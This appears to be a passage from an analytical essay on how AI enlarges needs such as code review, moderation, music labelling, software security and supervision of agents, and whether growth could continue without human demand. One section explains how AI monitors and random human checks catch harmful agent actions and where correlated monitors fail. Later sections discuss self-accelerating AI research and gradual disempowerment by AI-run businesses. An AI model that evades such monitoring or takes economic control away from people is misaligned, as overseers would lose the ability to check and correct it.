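Developers submit code as *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before adding them to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per developer with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. The company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

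For every 100 pull requests before the change, the shares that He and colleagues report imply roughly these numbers:

| | Before | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With an AI review | 19 | 260 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

AI reviewers took on most of the growth, but people also looked at more than twice as many pull requests as before and commented on about two-thirds more. They approved far more without comment and left about nine times as many without any human review. So the company used nearly every available response except a cap.

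The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people would have caught, or human review may never have prevented many reversals, in which case nobody needed to replace it. The data can't show which explanation is right, and a count of reversals misses problems that emerge slowly, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. He and colleagues also point out that researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers.

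Other evidence suggests that AI review gives limited relief. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, tested whether those who used AI for review had less difficulty handling the volume. The results did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty, and interviews suggested that teams often adopt it because they already have too much to read. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. At the company in the 2026 case study, the number of rounds was about the same, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance.

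Review is also only one step between writing code and having a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Autocomplete tools raised coding activity by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. According to MIT Sloan, this led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

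Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. An elasticity that low means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard textbook formula with this elasticity, in which AI effort *A* and human effort *H* have equal weight, is

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A and H both start at 1, output is also 1. Raising A by 180% while holding H constant increases output by 24%, and even unlimited AI would increase it by only 26%. Companies therefore have a strong reason to automate the human steps, but the low elasticity also suggests that AI had not yet replaced much of the work in those steps.

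The same study found a moderate increase in the number of new apps in four large app stores, but no increase in total app use. If nobody uses the extra software, a company could avoid part of the need for review by not writing it.

So AI has greatly increased the need for code review but is not the only way to meet it. To comment on the same share of pull requests as before, human reviewers at the company that adopted the doubling target would have had to comment on about 121 of the 310, rather than 65. Writing nearly twice as many reviews would have been expensive but possible. AI was probably the cheapest way to give routine changes a first check.

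### Scientific papers

Researchers post papers on arXiv, a preprint server, before or instead of publishing them in a journal. Volunteer moderators check that the papers belong there. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. AI tools helped drive the increase by making parts of research faster and easier.

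On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI and improves its moderation tools. Yet arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

October's extra day accounts for most of the increase, so the higher total doesn't show that the cap failed. Submissions per day rose by only about 1%, from 1,345 to 1,360, whereas doubling in two years requires growth of nearly 3% a month. The cap may have slowed the growth, but one month is too short to tell, especially since submissions vary with the academic calendar. The blogger telescoper (2026) also observes that the cap applies to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors, so members of a large collaboration can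 get around it by taking turns.

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv now bases how much science it accepts on how much time its moderators have, rather than on how much science people are doing. Although the monthly cap treats an excellent third paper the same as a worthless one, it reduces the moderators' work without requiring anyone to judge quality, which is the part that takes time.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has to judge the quality of submissions because it accepts only some of them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years. STOC has since listed 1,665. The programme committee has 99 members. If three members read each paper, each member would read about 50, compared with 24 before, although outside reviewers share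 the work.

The new rules limit each author to five submissions and make every submission public under its authors' names. Authors must also provide a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help prepare the slides but not to give the talk, and allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

Unlike arXiv's cap, the video rule makes each submission take more of the author's time, and someone who doesn't understand an AI-generated proof will find the talk hardest to give. The rule also lets a reviewer reject a paper after half an hour instead of spending days on the proof. But it may penalize good researchers who speak badly, and someone could rehearse a convincing talk about a proof they barely understand. STOC calls its policies experiments, and it won't announce its accepted papers until February 2027.

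STOC also lets reviewers use language models to check proofs and earlier work, provided they make their own judgements. It made submissions public partly so that reviewers could do this without breaching confidentiality. AI is therefore one of several ways to handle the increase in papers. The rules have not brought the number back down, but nothing suggests that AI review alone would have worked better.

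### Music

Deezer, a music streaming service, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which is more than half of all new tracks on peak days. The company's announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), reports that such tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Usually, someone uploads tracks and has software play them repeatedly to collect royalties.

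AI has increased the need to stop the fraud and created a need to tell listeners which tracks are AI-generated.

Deezer can fight the fraud without knowing how a track was made. It withholds royalties for all manipulated streams. Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*, reports that the company also plans to delete tracks that are connected with fraud or that nobody has played for several months. A small upload fee could also help. At €1 a song, it would hardly affect a band that releases ten songs a year, but it would come to €10,000 for someone who uploads 10,000.

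Labelling is harder. In a blind test for a survey that Deezer commissioned, 97% of people couldn't tell AI songs from a real one. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, and that about 57% of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 had at least one such track. These are different groups, so the figures don't show how many of those surveyed were wrong, but they suggest that many listeners can't spot AI music themselves.

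Deezer uses a detector trained on the output of AI music generators, because fraudsters would have reason to lie if it asked uploaders to declare AI music. The detector is also AI, but of a different kind from the systems that compose the songs.

The detector does more harm when it flags a human recording as AI than when it misses an AI track. When AI tracks make up half of a day's uploads, Deezer also receives about 90,000 other tracks. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of those, it would mislabel about 900 human recordings a day, and Deezer would stop recommending them. If it missed 1% of the AI tracks, about 900 would get through, but most would attract few listeners. The detector also has to keep up with new generators. Wendel says that Deezer can add detection for almost any generator if it has suitable examples, and that the company has made progress on detecting AI music without such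 examples.

Only AI seems to have met the need to label undeclared AI tracks on this scale. A possible alternative is to certify human music, for example by asking musicians for their recording files and checking a sample. But AI may learn to imitate those files too, and small bands might not bother to apply.

The need for labels on AI music depends on whether listeners care how a song was made, and 80% of those surveyed wanted them. Deezer now licenses its AI-music detector to other companies, so the large volume of AI music has created what Arthur calls an opportunity niche.

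### Software security

AI has increased the need for secure software by making flaws easier to find and exploit, but it did not create that need, since criminals attacked software long before AI could write code. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. The company gave the model to selected organizations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software.

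Here the same model can enlarge a need and help meet it. Restricting access to the model doesn't use AI, but it helps only until attackers have an equally good one. After that, defenders have to fix the flaws.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that standard defences are no longer enough and that people need proof that code is free of bugs. Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are code that many programs share. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But a proof can show that a property holds for every possible input, which testing usually can't.

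Developers commonly test such libraries by *fuzzing*, in which a computer runs a program on vast numbers of inputs and checks for crashes. A ten-byte input has 2⁸⁰ possible values, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 38 million years. A proof, derived from what the code does, covers every input at once.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how researchers automatically converted existing fuzzing tests into exact statements to prove, and how Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would crash the test program. In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow the program's memory.

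*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. Someone who read 1,000 lines a day would need almost 500 years to read them all. Nobody has to, because an ordinary program called Rocq checks every step, much as Lean does for mathematics. However, the statements that Claude proved cover only code compiled for RISC-V, a type of chip that few personal computers use. They also mostly concern memory errors, so a program can satisfy them and still show one customer another customer's bank balance.

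People can write proofs about code by hand, but verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI is therefore by far the cheapest way to produce proofs for a large amount of existing code, and nobody is likely to pay people to write them instead.

Developers can meet the wider need for secure software in many other ways. They can write new code in languages such as Rust, which prevent most memory errors, or run risky code in isolation so that a flaw does less damage. They can also delete features few people use. None of these methods quickly secures the large stock of old code. AI can also help with some of them, for example by translating old code into Rust.

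### AI that supervises AI

AI clearly created the need to supervise AI. People who run many AI agents need to know whether the agents are doing what they should, but the agents can act much faster than anyone can read what they did.

People already seem to be reviewing code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects in AI research and development. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for changes made with AI, and to 46% for changes with no detectable use of AI. Reviewers may be so busy with AI-written code that they neglect other code. But some changes in the second group may contain undeclared AI code, and people may now discuss code elsewhere, so the decline is not an exact measure of lost attention.

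Suppose AI agents take 10,000 actions a day, one of them is harmful, and a person has time to examine 100. If the person picks actions at random, the chance of finding the harmful one is 1%. Now suppose an AI monitor reads all 10,000, flags 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The person would still have about 100 actions to examine, but the chance that the harmful one is among them would be 90%.

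Random checks are much better at finding common faults. If 50 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, a sample of 100 would have about a 40% chance of including at least one, and a week of daily checks would raise that to about 97%. The case for AI supervision is therefore strongest for rare but serious failures.

A second AI monitor may add little if it is a copy of the first, because copies of one model often fail on the same cases. The monitors also need to be checked, but the chain of AIs checking other AIs can end with a person who examines a sample, or with an ordinary program that enforces a fixed rule.

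Fixed rules also reduce how much supervision an AI needs. An agent without access to a company's bank account can't empty it, so nobody has to watch for that. The company can also run fewer agents or require a person's approval before any action that would be hard to undo. These limits make the agents less useful. AI is the cheapest way to review everything that many agents do, but people decide how many agents to run and what they can access.

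### What "only" depends on

Of the needs in these five cases, only labelling undeclared AI music currently passes both parts of the test. Proving existing software and supervising large numbers of agents come close, but only if people insist on a particular method or scale. The evidence is much stronger for the weaker claim that AI enlarges needs that it can then meet more cheaply than anything else, and this supports reading 2.

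Winner's technological imperative explains why the weaker claim can feel like the strong one. A company that has decided to accept three times as much code does need a way to review it, and AI may be the only way it can afford. Accepting less code then stops looking like an option, though for now it is one, because the company still has people who remember how to review code and managers who could lower the target. If it trained no new reviewers for ten years, AI might go from being the cheapest answer to being the only practical one.

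## Could technology keep growing without human demand?

On reading 3, the demand that technology creates could sustain growth without human wants. This would require a closed loop, in which trucks and refineries multiply even though nobody wants to travel. Such a loop is mathematically possible if whoever controls the trucks and refineries keeps using them to build more. So far people have always been in control and have done much of the work. AI now does a growing part of the work, including AI research, so the question has become more practical.

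Two short models show what such a loop would require. Both are illustrations with made-up numbers.

### Chains of niches

Suppose each new technology opens *n* niches and inventors fill a fraction *f* of them. Each technology then leads, on average, to

R = n × f

more. If n is 3 and f is 0.25, R is 0.75. One technology leads to 0.75 of another, which leads to 0.56, then 0.42, and so on. Counting the first one, these add up to 1/(1 − R), or four technologies in all.

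| Share of niches filled (f) | R | Average number of technologies in the chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.32 | 0.96 | 25 |
| 0.35 | 1.05 | No limit |

Here, R reaches 1, the threshold for Arthur's cascades, when f is one third. As f approaches that value from below, even a small increase makes chains much longer. Chains grow without limit on average once f passes one third, but at first they grow slowly. At an f of 0.35, each round produces only 5% more new technologies than the one before, so the number per round takes about 14 rounds to double.

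Chains also vary a lot around the average. If inventors have a 35% chance of filling each niche, independently of the others, about 86% of chains that start from a single technology still die out. The other 14% grow forever and pull up the average. But a real economy starts with thousands of technologies, and with only 30 separate chains, the chance that all of them die out is about 1%.

AI may raise f by making invention cheaper. If filling a niche would earn a firm £50,000, the firm won't do it when development costs £80,000, but it will if AI cuts the cost to £20,000. AI may also raise n, as it did when faster coding created more need for code review. But it could lower n too, because one general AI model can replace separate programs for translation, transcription and drafting, along with whatever those programs needed. Nobody has measured n or f for a real economy, so nobody knows which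 side of the threshold we are on.

The model also leaves out buyers' budgets. If those budgets are fixed, buyers can't fill an ever-growing number of niches, and f has to fall as the niches multiply. So a chain can grow without limit only if spending grows with it.

### The same economy with and without customers

Imagine an economy that makes a single good, which people can either consume or use to make more of it. Each unit of output uses up 0.6 units of input. If consumers want 100 units, producers need 60 more as inputs, then 36 to make those 60, then 21.6 to make those 36, and so on. Total output is

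100 / (1 − 0.6) = 250

or 2.5 times final demand. This is the simplest case of the input-output analysis that the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s.

Producers buy 150 of the 250 units, so most demand in this economy is derived. But if consumers stop buying, producers have no orders to fill and output falls to zero. Reading 2 is therefore true here, at least as a count of purchases, but reading 3 is false.

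That result assumes that producers make only what they need to fill orders. The mathematician John von Neumann dropped this assumption in a growth model he published in 1937, in which owners consume nothing and put everything they produce back into production. With the same technology as before, each unit of output takes 0.6 units of input, so 100 units of input make about 167 units of output. Those make 278, and then 463. After ten periods, output is about 165 times the initial 100 units, although the owners have sold nothing to consumers.

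Most owners would do something in between. If they put a share *s* of their output back into production, the economy grows by a factor of s/0.6 each period:

| Share put back into production | Growth factor | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.83 | The economy shrinks |
| 60% | 1.00 | It stays the same size, as in the example with 100 units of final demand |
| 80% | 1.33 | It grows by a third each period |
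| 100% | 1.67 | It grows as fast as the technology allows |

The need for inputs is the same in every row, but the owners' decision differs. A technical need therefore becomes demand only when someone with resources decides to meet it.

Von Neumann's model includes workers, but it treats their food as an input, like fuel for a truck, and assumes that labour and natural resources never run short. An economy without people would need machines to do all the mining, building and repairing. To grow, it would also have to produce more than it used up. If making one unit took 1.1 units of input, the economy would shrink however much was reinvested, and shortages of land or energy could eventually put any growing economy in that position.

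The Soviet economy of the 1930s partly resembled von Neumann's case. Planners put much of the country's steel and machinery into making more steel and machinery while households went short of food and clothes. This shows that heavy industry can grow fast with little regard for consumers. But the planners had human reasons for it, including fear of war, so it isn't an example of growth without human wants. A billionaire who simply likes owning factories isn't an example either, because those factories are final demand, like the collector's car. Reading 3 requires an owner, or something that acts like one, that keeps reinvesting when no person wants the result.

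### AI research that feeds itself

AI developers use their own products to make better ones, so AI research is the closest thing we have to a loop of this kind. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% when they wrote the code that runs finished models for users.

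Researchers may have become better at choosing which tasks to hand over, so the increases may not measure ability alone. A 46% success rate is also far from a closed loop. A project of five such tasks would succeed about 2% of the time if nobody stepped in when one failed.

AI agents are already a large input into research. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day at the prices customers pay, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the agents. People still supplied many of the ideas. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff discussed ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra and credited them to humans, but said the company's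 coding agent, Codex, helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks the share of research and development that the company's model Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad instruction under human supervision. According to The Rundown AI, the share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind that figure, so the figure may reflect Claude's errors in judging its own work.

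Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how a team of Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best result the strong model could achieve. The agents closed 97%, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

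The best outside evidence on overall speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), fast enough to make a year's worth of progress in a little over six months. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

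If AI doubles the speed of research and the speed then stays there, progress is faster but does not keep accelerating, so there is not yet a feedback loop. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on how much each improvement in AI helps researchers make the next one.

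### How research could speed itself up

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) imagine that AI systems can do all AI research while the number of computer chips stays fixed. Better software would then let the same chips do more research, which would produce even better software.

The outcome depends on a number they call *r*, which is how many times software doubles in efficiency each time the total amount of research doubles. Twice as efficient software provides twice as much research effort. But if good ideas are getting harder to find, the next doubling also needs more effort. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes a year:

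| r | Time for the next three doublings | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 24, 48 and 96 months | Progress slows down |
| 1 | 12, 12 and 12 months | Progress is steady |
| 2 | 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months | Progress speeds up |

When r is 2, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within about three and a half years. This is impossible, so some physical limit must slow the growth before then, but a great deal of growth could happen first.

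Eth and Davidson argue that past rates of improvement in AI software suggest r could be above 1, which would make AI research unusual. In the debate over falling returns to research, critics put β at about 3 for the data of Bloom and colleagues, which corresponds to an r of about one third. AI software might well differ from crops and medicines, since a programmer can test an idea in hours. But these estimates for AI software come from a period when the number of researchers and the supply of chips were both growing, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

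Fixed hardware could also hold the process back because training a large model takes months and many ideas need big experiments to test them. Eth and Davidson think developers could work around both problems, for instance by improving existing models instead of training new ones from scratch. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, treats the need for big experiments as a key point of disagreement, because an idea that works in a small model may not work in a large one.

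A small test can also make a very good idea look ordinary. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. In experiments that used about 10¹⁵ calculations, switching to the Transformer helped as much as a sixfold increase in computing power. At 10¹⁷ calculations it helped as much as a 28-fold increase, and by extrapolation, about a 91-fold increase at the scale on which researchers introduced it in 2017. If most big advances are like this, much of the apparent progress in software depends on having more chips, and a loop with fixed hardware would run more slowly than past progress suggests.

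In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives evidence for both sides. He writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best available at the time, and outsiders have usually overestimated the number. But Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These statements are compatible because a company can use a moderate amount of computing to train the model it sells and much more on the experiments that showed how to train it.

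Even a fully automated research department would need chips, electricity and buildings. People design chip factories, mine copper and connect power stations, and they want to be paid. Automating AI research would therefore remove people from only one part of the loop.

### Where the money comes from

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). It still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. The company has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is more than 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Its suppliers are therefore building for much larger sales than Anthropic has now.

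Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, so nearly all demand for its AI is derived demand. A bank, for example, buys AI to serve its account holders and would stop paying for it if they left.

Some AI companies are one another's customers and investors. In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, running on Nvidia chips, while Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. A month earlier OpenAI had agreed to buy AMD chips that would draw six gigawatts of power, and AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing as the project met its targets. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and sold it computing capacity.

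Some of the money in these deals leaves the AI industry, so they are not a closed loop. Suppose AI companies spend 60 cents of every dollar they receive on products from other AI companies, and the other 40 cents on wages, electricity, construction and other outside expenses. Then, by the same arithmetic as before, $100 from outside the industry supports $250 of sales within it. Without outside money, sales would fall by 40% in each round of spending.

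Outside money can come from investors instead of customers. Investors can keep the industry growing for years, as they are doing now, because they expect customers to come later. If they stop expecting that, the growth stops. In the late 1990s Lucent and Nortel, which made telephone equipment, lent money to the companies that bought it. Many of those companies built far more capacity than people would pay for and went bankrupt after 2000, and the equipment makers' sales collapsed. AI has far more paying users than those networks had, but its suppliers also depend on final demand.

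### When people have less to spend

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed argument that an economy could drift away from human wants. It argues that this could happen without any AI system seizing power, as companies and governments replace people with AI, one decision at a time, because AI does the job better or more cheaply.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy mostly produces what people want because people have money, and most people have money because employers need their work. If AI replaces that work, wages stop being the main way money reaches households, and firms have less reason to make what households want. AI systems may also make more of the decisions about investment and suppliers.

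Competition makes this hard to resist. A firm that requires close human oversight may lose to one that lets AI decide. This is a new form of Ellul's argument about managers. People also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which makes the takeover more likely. Voters could ask the state to step in, but Kulveit and colleagues expect a government funded by taxes from AI companies to depend less on its citizens and listen to them less.

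They distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may live well but influence a shrinking part of the economy, and nearly all economic activity might eventually go toward running AI systems. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

The one-good economy shows how people could become richer and less important at once. At first it makes 250 units, people consume 100 of them, and output doesn't grow. Suppose people's share then falls from 40% to 10%, and the owners put the other 90% back into production. Consumption drops to 25 units, but the economy now grows by half each period:

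| Periods after the change | Output | What people consume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 250 | 25 |
| 2 | 563 | 56 |
| 4 | 1,266 | 127 |
| 6 | 2,848 | 285 |

After four periods people consume more than they ever did, even though nine tenths of output is reinvested, but they might not survive the first three periods. The calculation also leaves out scarce goods. If the growing economy uses up farmland, people could be short of food even when the economy's owners have plenty of computing to sell.

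Kulveit and colleagues combine two changes that could happen separately. In the first, workers lose their wages while other people, such as shareholders, receive the profits. Final demand then comes from fewer people, but it is still human, and a small group can want a great deal. For growth to continue without human wants, owners must also lose control of what they own or never want to spend it. The argument for this second change relies more on speculation about AI systems that run companies too fast and intricately for anyone to follow.

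The scenario also assumes continued technical progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment generally share this assumption. If AI stopped improving while people could still do some important jobs better than it can, households would still earn wages from those jobs.

### People as the bottleneck

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that people and organizations set. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need for safety. They don't treat this delay as fixed, and ask how to make testing faster. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that change would be slow in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute),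 which compares AI with electricity and the internet. The slow adoption of electric motors and servers supports their argument.

They also doubt that AI can yet do the kind of research the loop depends on. Most tests of AI research use tasks with a clear measure of success, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. They asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team calls its findings tentative, citing its small sample and its known position in the debate. Anthropic would reply that brilliant ideas are rare in AI, that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this well.

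Bottlenecks also affect who has money to spend. Demirer and colleagues estimated that AI and human effort are poor substitutes in software development. In the textbook formula that fits their estimate, AI and people start with equal shares of income, assuming each is paid for what a little more of it would add. If AI effort then rises by 180% and human effort stays the same, the human share rises from 50% to about 96%, because the human work that limits production becomes more valuable as AI becomes plentiful. If AI learned to do that work too, the estimate would no longer apply and the human share could fall towards zero. So Kulveit and colleagues' fear about wages and Kapoor and colleagues' belief in lasting bottlenecks can't both be right for the same jobs at the same time.

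AI companies may adopt AI faster than most organizations because they are young, know the technology well and can reorganize around it quickly. An AI company could automate its research while hospitals took decades to change. But hospitals are also customers, so if they adopt AI slowly, the company earns less and has less to spend on chips, unless investors or a government make up the difference.

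| | Eth and Davidson | Kulveit and colleagues | Kapoor and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What could slow the process | Falling returns to research, long training runs, computing for experiments | People acting together, though competition makes this hard | Slow change in organizations, and research with no clear test of success |
| Who controls the machines | Outside their question | Owners at first, but AI systems may make more and more of the decisions | People, through institutions that need reform |
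| Who has money to spend | Outside their question | Workers lose it, and owners may keep it for a time | Not treated directly, but people keep earning while production needs them |

Eth and Davidson could be right about software even if Kulveit and colleagues are wrong about the economy. Rapid progress in AI could make a few companies very rich, and their owners could spend the money on themselves, give it away or lose it to taxes.

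### Owners that never spend

Another argument for Reading 3 is that owners who reinvest more end up with most of the wealth. Suppose two owners in the one-good economy start with 100 units each. One reinvests all output, and the other consumes a fifth of it each period. After ten periods, the first has about 16,500 units and the second about 1,800. If some AI-run businesses never paid anything to humans, they could come to own most of the economy, even if nearly all other owners wanted to spend.

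No AI system legally owns anything today. Companies own AI systems, and people own the companies, often through pension funds. Shareholders who let an AI make every investment decision could still vote for a dividend. Systems that set their own tasks have not yet shown any purpose beyond the one their designers gave them. But an AI without purposes of its own could still reinvest for ever by following an instruction from somebody who had since died.

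Peter Thellusson, a London merchant, tried this with human trustees. When he died in 1797, he left most of his fortune, about £600,000, to grow untouched until every son, grandson and great-grandson alive at his death had died. People feared that the fund would grow large enough to threaten the country's finances. The courts upheld the will, but in 1800 Parliament prevented others from copying it by generally limiting such funds to 21 years. When the trustees finally divided the estate in 1859, it was worth little more than at the start, because legal fees and poor management had used up most of the growth.

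An AI might run such a fund much better. Parliament could still have limited a well-run fund, since it made the law that let trusts hold property. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, it is less certain that a future parliament would do so, because taxes on the fund might be paying for most of what the government does.
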